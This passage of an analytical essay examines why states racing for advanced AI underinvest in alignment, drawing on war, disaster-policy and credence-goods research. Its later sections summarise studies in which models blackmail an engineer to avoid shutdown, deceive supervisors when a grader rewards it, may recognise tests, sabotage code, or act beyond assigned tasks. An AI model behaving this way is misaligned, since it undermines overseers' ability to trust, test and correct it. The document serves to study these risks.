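Gan had to hold safety spending constant because companies in the model would otherwise spend too much on it. They earn nothing from computing power used for customers, so they would move all of it into safety, whereas real companies need their customers' money. But Gan also works out what happens if every company must spend more on safety or if safety research becomes more productive, and these results are the most relevant to alignment spending in a race.

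If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old pace. But the companies would race faster because their systems were less dangerous, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain in safety. The survival-minded state in Katzke and Futerman's example would react the same way, since better alignment made it more willing to build. The added safety that gives a state a private reason to fund alignment therefore also gives it some reason to race faster.

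If every company had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the risk in the race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share under the common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

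## Why a state that is behind may accept more risk

In Roussel and colleagues' model of two unequal states, the trailing state sometimes raced while the leading one paused. Similarly, leaders who are losing a war may fight on despite heavy losses for a small chance of victory. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking a bad bet because only a win would save one's position.

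### Leaders who prolong losing wars

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced this behaviour to how voters control their leaders. A leader knows much more than the public about a possible war, and may be too eager or too reluctant to fight it. Voters can't tell whether the decision was sensible at the time, so they judge it by the result and remove leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But voters also remove some competent leaders who were unlucky, and the threat gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue a war that well-informed voters would end.

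Suppose a country would lose 20 units of value by making peace now. If it fights on, it has a 10 percent chance of a victory that gains it 50 units and a 90 percent chance of a defeat that loses it 100. It would lose 85 units on average by fighting on, so it should make peace. But its leader would certainly lose office by making peace and has a 10 percent chance of keeping it by fighting. A worse defeat would not add to the leader's loss, because voters can remove a leader only once.

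*Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) compares democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which lie between the two. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. A moderate peace therefore did not protect them, and wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides. *War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000) supports the statistics with four case studies from the First World War.

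In later data from *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008), about 8 percent of leaders who left office by regular means, such as elections, went on to suffer exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those whom rivals removed irregularly, usually in a coup. People who seize power want to stop the old leader from rallying supporters against them. International conflict had a significant effect on the risk of irregular removal but little effect on the risk of regular removal.

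Downs and Rocke's explanation relies on voters knowing less than their leader, but *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) showed that leaders may gamble even when everyone knows how the war is going. In a simplified version of its model, a leader needs a result of at least 50 out of 100 to stay in office. If the war is heading for a 30, settling means certain removal, while a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 60 gives the leader a 50 percent chance of staying in office. If the war is heading for a 70, the same leader has reason to be cautious, because settling keeps them in office and a gamble with an even chance of 40 or 100 might not.

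Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Its leaders expected to lose a long war. They refused to offer workers political reform, so they needed land and money from defeated enemies to reward the people for their sacrifices. They feared that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. On 9 January 1917 they chose unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. It did, and by the end of 1918 Germany had lost and the monarchy had fallen.

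British leaders knew that the submarines might be coming, but they expected to win and preferred facing the submarines to offering terms that Germany's rulers could accept. In Goemans and Fey's model, the winning side offers such terms only if its own supporters care more about the outcome than the losing side's supporters do. Goemans and Fey use Germany to show that the mechanism can operate, but we can't infer from a single case how often it does.

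Other research suggests that regime type matters less than Goemans first thought. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, found that audiences at home mainly punish leaders whom they hold responsible for a lost war, including those who took office during the war but had political ties to the person who started it. *War outcomes and leader tenure* adds that the leader must also be vulnerable to removal, and this vulnerability varies greatly among non-democracies. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, found that leaders concede more when the outcome has less effect on their hold on power and when losing power is less dangerous.

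A government that falls behind in AI will therefore not necessarily gamble. Neither the United States nor China is an obvious example of a mixed regime. A Chinese leader with firm control of the party might stay in power after coming second, and an American president who lost the race would probably face an election rather than execution. A new president from the other party could also blame the defeat on their predecessor.

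### The same gamble with AI

The decision model shows when a trailing state would make this kind of bet. A state that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe cares only about q(1 − p), its chance of a controlled win. Suppose a cautious plan gives it a 10 percent chance of coming first (q) and a 10 percent risk from its own AI (p). A reckless plan, which skips most of the alignment work, raises q to 0.30 but p to 0.60. The chances of a controlled win are

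cautious: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

reckless: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.

The state therefore gambles. If the rival's AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the gamble raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 10 to 25 percent, but makes the state only three percentage points more likely to win with its AI under control.

A state that could tolerate defeat would choose differently. In the table, a controlled win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −1, and the rival's AI again has a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe.

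| Plan | If a safe defeat is worth 0.2 | If defeat is as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the race | 0.08 | −1.00 |
| Race cautiously | 0.15 | −0.82 |
| Race recklessly | 0.00 | −0.76 |

With these numbers, the reckless plan beats the cautious one only if a safe defeat is worth less than about −0.67, which is in the bottom sixth of the range between a catastrophe and a controlled win. A state may also gamble because it fears that its rival will be careless. Even a state that values a safe defeat at 0.2 would gamble if it thought the rival's AI had more than a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A leading state that can show its AI is safe therefore gives the trailing state less reason to gamble.

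Being far behind makes the gamble more tempting because the state has little to lose. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.60 cuts the chance that a win will be controlled from 90 to 40 percent. To make up for this, a state that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe must multiply its chance of coming first by more than 2.25. If, as before, the final gap between the two projects has a standard deviation of six months, a state three months behind would have to save about six months by cutting corners, while a state twelve months behind would have to save only a little over two. A state whose chance of winning is above 44 percent would never accept this bet, because it can't multiply that chance by 2.25.

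The leader of a state that is behind may want to gamble even when the state should not. If defeat would mean prison or execution, the leader may see little difference between defeat and an AI catastrophe, and so choose a reckless plan when a cautious one would be better for the country. But an AI catastrophe might also kill the leader, while a president who lost an election could expect a comfortable retirement. Leaders who expect to survive defeat therefore have less reason to gamble on AI than to prolong a war from the safety of the capital.

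### How bad second place would be

The case for accepting more risk depends on losing the race being almost as bad as a catastrophe. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the most thorough comparison of the arguments, considers a scenario in which the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power entirely or China would no longer be a great power.

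Such a defeat could begin with one country automating AI research. A small lead could then grow quickly, because there is still enormous room for better algorithms and more chips. The leading country could interfere with its rivals' AI projects and gain an overwhelming economic advantage, then a military one. It might promise not to use this power against them, but Delaney doubts that any such promise could bind it once other countries could no longer put pressure on it. The United States could build an AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any attempt to build an AI that would help, but it might not want to restrict itself that much.

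Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that defeat would be so complete. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or defend perfectly against them. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network. Delaney considers whether tiny drones could jam missile launchers, but expects that dozens of warheads might survive, so an attacker would have to be willing to lose cities.

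Fearon's argument is convincing about invasion, but a country can lose a great deal without being invaded. The Soviet Union's thousands of nuclear warheads did not stop it from breaking up in 1991 or keep its Communist Party in power. For the party's leaders, this was close to total defeat. Most citizens went through years of hardship, but they were far better off than if everyone had died. Both outcomes that Delaney counts as disempowerment could likewise be disastrous for China's rulers but far less bad than extinction for its people.

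A trailing state may also catch up. A one-week lead does not give a state control of the world. As Delaney points out, the advantage depends on how far apart the two sides' capabilities are. If progress is fairly slow, or if the trailing state can keep stealing the leader's models, the gap may never become large enough to be decisive. China's shortage of computing power makes it harder to catch up through theft, because a stolen model is less useful to a country that can run fewer copies of it.

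Suppose a state thinks that coming second will lead either to subjection, worth −0.9, or to a tolerable position protected by its nuclear weapons, worth 0.5. In the example above, it would prefer the reckless plan only if it were more than 83 percent sure of subjection. The arguments on both sides are so speculative that it's hard to see how anyone could be that sure. Delaney also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. People who doubt that the race will lead to superintelligence have little reason to risk everything to win it.

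Leaders may still be that sure, with or without good reason. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A government might attack first if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. In the decision model, the same false belief would lower the value the government placed on a safe defeat and could lead it to build a dangerous AI of its own.

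A state that is behind could also threaten the leading state's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that great powers will sabotage a rival's project rather than let it reach superintelligence alone, with attacks that could range from hacking to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months by such sabotage if it expected to be disempowered, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Combined with the 70 percent chance that China expects disempowerment, this gives about a 25 percent chance that the strategy works.

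Sabotage could start a war, but it could also give a trailing state something to bargain with. Delaney reasons that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack data centres, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. A trailing state that can get such a deal has less need to gamble on an AI it can't control. Russia has less to offer because it can't compete in AI, and Delaney suggests it may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage.

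### Giving up the race

Some trailing states may stop racing. Economists have studied this in patent races, where several firms spend money on research but only the first to succeed gets the patent. If staying in the race costs 20 and a firm has a 10 percent chance of a patent worth 100, it expects to lose 10 and should drop out. Once its rivals have dropped out, the leading firm can slow down.

A state that stops building advanced AI still faces the consequences of its rival's AI. In the table, a state that could live with defeat gains only about 0.07 by racing cautiously rather than giving up. If the drawbacks of racing outweighed that gain, perhaps because the state needed the same chips and engineers to put existing AI to work in its economy, it would do better to drop out. A state that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe would give up only if the drawbacks outweighed a gain of 0.24.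 Two states equally far behind may therefore make opposite choices, depending on how bad they think defeat would be.

Fear of a catastrophe can also persuade a trailing state to stop, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model when a loss of control would do enough harm. But they assume that both states see the danger, and a state that believes its AI is safe does not have this reason to stop.

### A leading state that expects to be overtaken

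A state can be ahead today and still expect to lose. Suppose a leading state thinks its rival will soon have more computing power. If it continues carefully, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, and its AI would then have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Rushing now would raise these figures to 60 percent each. If the state considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, it will rush, because its chance of winning without a catastrophe rises from 18 to 24 percent. But suppose it values such a win at 1, a safe defeat at 0.2 and a catastrophe at −1, and the rival's AI would also carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Caution is then worth about 0.22 and rushing about −0.09, so the state will stay cautious.

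Declining powers sometimes start wars because they don't trust a rising rival to treat them well later and would rather fight while they are still stronger. An American government might see the present as its best chance to win if it expected China to solve its chip shortage by the 2030s, as Alexander does, and thought defeat would be permanent. It would then have much the same reason to cut alignment work as a state that was already behind.

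But the leading state can also bargain from a strong position while it is ahead. It could offer to slow down if its rival accepted limits and inspections, and the rival might prefer that deal to years of trying to catch up. The rival may be tempted to break the agreement once it catches up, though, so the leading state would want terms it could still enforce after losing its lead.

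## Why leaders underweight unlikely AI failures

Unlike the leaders in the last few examples, real leaders have to guess how dangerous their AI is, and that guess largely determines how much they will give up for alignment. In the decision model, the hostile state, which cares only about its chance of a controlled win, would give up about six percentage points of its chance of coming first to halve a 20 percent risk, but only half a point to halve a 2 percent risk.

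The table extends this to other beliefs. The last column uses the earlier example of a state three months ahead, with a standard deviation of six months in the final gap.

| Risk the leaders believe in | Lowest acceptable chance of winning, from 50 percent | Longest acceptable delay to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 44.4 percent | 38 days |
| 10 percent | 47.4 percent | 18 days |
| 5 percent | 48.7 percent | 9 days |
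| 2 percent | 49.5 percent | 4 days |
| 0.1 percent | 49.97 percent | 4 hours |

Misjudging the risk of losing control of its AI hurts a state even if it cares only about its own interests. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent, but leaders believe it is 2 percent. An alignment programme would halve the risk but lower their chance of winning the race from 50 to 47 percent. They reject it because they think it would cut their chance of winning and keeping control from 49 to about 46.5 percent. At the true risk, the programme would have raised that chance from 40 to 42.3 percent.

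### Learning about danger from experience

How people treat a rare danger depends on how they learn about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money.

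One pair resembled the decision whether to spend money on safety. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by clicking. Across all six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who clicked chose as if rare events were less likely than they were.

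Part of the explanation is that the students stopped clicking too soon. They typically tried each button about seven times, and seven tries will miss a 10 percent event almost half the time. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Students also relied more on recent outcomes, with those from the second half of their clicks predicting 75 percent of their choices and those from the first half 59 percent.

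The effect is smaller in a larger body of evidence. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, but on one measure it nearly disappeared when both were risky. A racing state has no safe option, because it may lose the race if it spends time on alignment, so these experiments may exaggerate how much its leaders would underweight unlikely failures.

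It is also unclear whether leaders resemble the students who read the odds or those who learned from experience. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a president can know about one only from descriptions, and people who read the odds of a rare loss tend to be too careful. But experts don't agree on the odds of an AI catastrophe, and a president's own staff use AI every day without disaster. Experience can also lead people to discount a warning they have read and understood. In experiments that stated the odds and then let people choose repeatedly, people at first preferred a certain loss of 1 to a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, but came to prefer the gamble within five rounds of seeing the results.

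### Near misses that look like safety

Organisations that investigate every fault can drift in the same way. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber O-ring seals in shuttle booster rockets. NASA engineers knew about the erosion and kept approving launches. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why each approval seemed sensible at the time. The flight after a damaged one often had less damage or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Engineers thought very unusual damage was unlikely to recur, and they took frequent damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected.

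Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Seventeen years later NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a similar history of foam breaking off and striking the craft. Managers grounded the shuttle for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but they would not delay the schedule to study an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA's four levels of review before each launch didn't help much, because senior officials relied on information from project engineers who had already judged the damage acceptable.

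Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger disaster, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. The managers' lowest figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

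The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, but this record only slightly favoured the managers' estimate of the risk over the engineers'. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if the managers were right, and still had a 79 percent chance if the engineers were. The shuttle flew 135 missions in all and lost two, which is close to what the engineers expected.

AI developers now have near misses of their own. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had acted beyond the tasks people gave them (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). A government could take these incidents as a warning, or as proof that companies catch such behaviour in time. If the companies fix the models and the next few cause no trouble, officials will be in much the same position as NASA's engineers after a flight that left the seals undamaged.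 Their position may be worse, because NASA could inspect its seals for damage, while nobody can yet reliably measure how well aligned an AI is.

### What voters reward

A leader who sees the danger may still gain little by acting on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief spending after disasters from $1 to $10 per person in a county won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, while spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no measurable benefit for the party.

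Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented, on average, about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The next project funded would probably save less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

Voters seemed to reward disaster relief only when it was paid to individuals, not when it benefited a whole community, such as by clearing debris. This is discouraging for alignment, which prevents a disaster rather than relieving one and does not involve payments to individuals.

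Voters may value prevention more than these results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, note that Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions. In their national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even at the cost of higher taxes. Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), reports that 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures.

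The two findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues think this likely, because relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas a prevented flood goes unreported. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If they are right, a president who publicised alignment work might win more votes with it than advisers expect. But people who support flood defences because they have seen floods may not feel the same about alignment work.

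Short terms in office weaken the incentive further. If a crisis that would make a military AI disobey has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, a president who serves four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving before it comes. Most of the benefit of preventing the failure would go to later presidents. Short terms can't be the whole explanation, though, because Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one term. Short terms would also matter less if the danger were close, because the current president would face the consequences. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

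### Choosing a convenient expert

Experts on AI disagree even more widely than NASA's engineers and managers did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. These answers are three years old and concern the whole world's AI, not one state's, so leaders can't apply them directly to a decision. But the disagreement is wide enough that a leader can find a reputable scientist who supports almost any policy.

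Suppose two equally credible experts tell a president that the risk is 20 percent and 0.1 percent. The president can't tell who is right, so the sensible estimate is the average, about 10 percent. According to the table, a risk that high justifies a delay of 18 days to halve it. A president who listens only to the more reassuring expert will accept a delay of four hours. The president should be about half as worried as the pessimist, but in practice can treat the disagreement as a reason to do nothing.

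Warnings from AI companies may serve the companies' interests, for instance by encouraging rules that keep out competitors, so a president might reasonably discount a company's estimate of the danger. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with China. Dismissing the estimate entirely would make sense only if the company's warning were the only evidence of danger, but two former Anthropic safety researchers had also gone public with their fears a few days before Amodei did.

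### Rare threats that governments did take seriously

Governments sometimes do the opposite and spend enormous sums on a rare threat. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart estimated that the United States spent more than an extra $1 trillion on domestic security over the next decade. They calculated that this was worth its cost only if it prevented more than four attacks every day on the scale of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010.

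Healy and Malhotra's figures show the same shift. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. But the total including grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism, doubled from $1.75 to $3.55. Leaders were willing to pay for prevention, but of terrorism rather than natural disasters.

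This fits the experiments better than it first seems to, because almost every American had just watched the rare event happen, and the people in Haifa who had experienced the large loss were much more willing to pay to avoid it. With terrorism, leaders could also promise to defeat an enemy, and everyone saw the victims' names and faces.

Covid-19 helps to separate these influences, because it was recent and killed over a million Americans, but no enemy caused it. In 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress never provided most of the money. A recent disaster with many deaths was evidently not enough to secure the funding. One case can't prove that an enemy would have made the difference, and Congress may also have been reluctant because it had just spent trillions of dollars on the pandemic itself.

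Misuse of AI, like terrorism, can give leaders a culprit and victims to point to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely backed by the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Hidden misalignment offers no culprit or victims until it causes harm, so leaders may find it easier to fund defences against hackers than research on whether their own AI would obey in a crisis.

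A race also makes leaders fear a rival state, which does not help alignment. When they fear the rival more than their own AI, coming second seems worse to them and they become less willing to slow down. An AI accident with many victims might change their priorities, but they could also respond by blaming the rival and racing harder.

### The warnings of 2026

The incidents and warnings of 2026 did get leaders' attention. By mid-September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the two presidents should share a Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal, which he thought could fit on one page.

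Leaders' attention did not quickly lead to action. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart official AI talks, which had not taken place since 2024. American officials hoped for at least one round devoted to AI before Xi's visit on September 24, but after many delays, negotiators squeezed the subject into a meeting about trade and other issues.

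The warnings did not visibly raise Trump's estimate of the danger either. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen. Chen (2026) cites Reuters for the remark in a Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, and adds that when asked about slowing down or regulating the industry, Trump answered that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making American policy look reckless, but the remark is consistent with a leader who has chosen the most comfortable estimate.

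### A mistaken estimate and a knowing discount

A leader's public dismissal of AI risk does not show what the leader believes. One president might mistakenly think the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent when it is really 20 percent. Another might know it is 20 percent but expect only one in ten such catastrophes to happen during their term, and not care about the rest. The second president therefore also acts on a risk of 2 percent, and both will accept a delay of no more than four days.

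Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* attributes the shuttle disaster to a mistake, not to misconduct by managers who knew they were risking the crew's lives. The neglect of flood control looks more deliberate. A president could know that preparedness saves money and still expect disaster relief to win more votes.

The argument that a selfish state will pay for alignment relies on a fourth premise, that the state can see the danger. This premise is false under the mistaken president. The indifferent president sees the danger, but the argument still fails because it assumes that the state and its leader have the same interests. Better evidence would persuade only the mistaken president. To move the indifferent one, voters or colleagues would have to make neglect politically damaging while that president was still in office.

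The two presidents would also respond differently to a cheap, reliable test of whether the risk was 2 or 20 percent. The mistaken president would find the test well worth buying if he or she had any doubt about the 2 percent figure. The indifferent president would have no use for the result and might prefer that nobody ran the test, since a published figure of 20 percent would be hard to explain to voters.

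## Whether a state can tell that its AI is aligned

Nobody has built a cheap, reliable test of how dangerous an AI is, so even a president who badly wants an obedient AI has to rely on someone else's assurance that it is. Economists have studied buyers in this position since the 1970s, often using car repair and medical care as examples.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as a coat, before they pay for it, but they learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

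Car repairs are a standard example. A driver brings in a rattling car, the mechanic replaces several parts, and the rattle stops. The driver still doesn't know whether one new part would have been enough, or whether the mechanic changed the filter listed on the bill. The mechanic may also have ignored a worn brake that will fail next winter. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after paying the bill.

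Everyday obedience in an AI is an experience good, because an army soon notices if its planning AI ignores one order in ten. Obedience in a future crisis is a credence good. The crisis would show whether the AI is safe, but it may come only once, and a state that has lost control of its AI can't switch to another supplier.

Suppose careful alignment work costs a laboratory 60 and produces an AI worth 100 to the state, while careless work costs 10 and produces one worth 30. The state can't tell them apart. If half the laboratories are careful, an AI is worth 65 on average, so the state will pay up to 65. At that price a careful laboratory earns 5 and a careless one earns 55, so some careful laboratories will start cutting corners. Once only 40 percent are careful, the average value falls to 58, which is less than careful work costs. The remaining careful laboratories then give up or cut corners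 too, leaving the state with only careless AI, for which it will pay at most 30. It would have paid the 60 that careful work costs if it could have recognised it. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

### An experiment with honest and dishonest sellers

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested how 936 students behaved as buyers and sellers in such a market. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller found out which treatment was needed. A treatment was worth 10 to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. Buyers saw the prices and decided whether to trade, then sellers chose what to provide and what to charge. Each group played 16 rounds.

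The researchers varied four conditions. Liability meant sellers had to provide a treatment that worked. Verifiability meant they could charge only for the treatment they provided, although the buyer still didn't know whether it was the right one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among four sellers. In the table, cheating means giving the cheap treatment to a buyer who needed the expensive one.

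| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Cheating | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability, but on its own it made almost no difference. Competition lowered prices and reputation attracted buyers, but neither made sellers significantly less likely to cheat when there were no other safeguards. Even with no safeguards, 27 percent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round.

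Reputation had much more effect in similar experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always found out if a seller had cheated. Dulleck and colleagues think this may explain the difference, because in their own market a buyer who needed only the cheap treatment learned nothing about the seller's honesty. Similarly, an AI company's good reputation is evidence that its AI obeys in everyday use, which customers can check, but much weaker evidence that it would obey in a crisis.

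A state may go for years without the feedback these students had. They learned after every round whether their problem had been solved, and were much less likely to trade in the next round if it hadn't been (32 percent did, compared with 57 percent after a successful treatment).

### Passing the test

A state that buys AI from a company can demand proof that the company did the alignment work it billed for. Verifiability provided roughly this in the experiment, but such proof doesn't show whether the work was enough. The company may not know either. The sellers in the experiment could diagnose the problem perfectly, but AI developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic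 considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It acknowledges that this judgement is limited by, among other things, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

A developer can also improve a test score without improving much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a test that puts Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas where they might misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered this to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to 3 percent, and a larger set of these to about 1 percent. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate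 automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

They also trained the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This training matched the best score on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better in a broader audit. A buyer who saw only the original test would have rated the two models about equally. In this case the better training was no more expensive, so a laboratory that knew about it would have had no reason to use the worse kind. But somebody had to discover it first, and a laboratory that cared only about the score could have stopped looking once the worse kind had reached it.

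A model may also behave well only because it has learned what earns a good score. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The model might learn to do what its developer wants or whatever the grader rewards, and these look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. According to some of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. Other documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders preferred. The researchers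 then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe any model OpenAI released. But they show how a model could do very well on honesty tests and still deceive its owner wherever it had learned that deception is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the bad behaviour may only teach such a model what graders reward in that setting.

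How much a state learns from a passed test depends on how often a dangerous AI would fail it. Suppose a safe AI always passes, and a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its AI is dangerous. A pass lowers that estimate to 11 percent if a dangerous AI would fail half the time, but only to 19.7 percent if it would fail 2 percent of the time.

Tests work better for faults that researchers already understand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best fixes beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. They also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer behavioural audits and on larger models. This is good evidence that a high score can reflect a real improvement, but it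 doesn't cover faults that nobody has thought to measure. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". New faults also keep appearing. A year after describing models that resorted to blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reported four more kinds of failure in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

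### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read an AI's internal workings, they could rely less on its behaviour to judge whether it is aligned. Alignment would then be closer to a search good, which a buyer can inspect before purchase. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to read models by breaking them down into parts that people can understand. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on December 3 that the team had moved away from seeking a full explanation towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team's newer tools translate some of a model's internal activity into text, but it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

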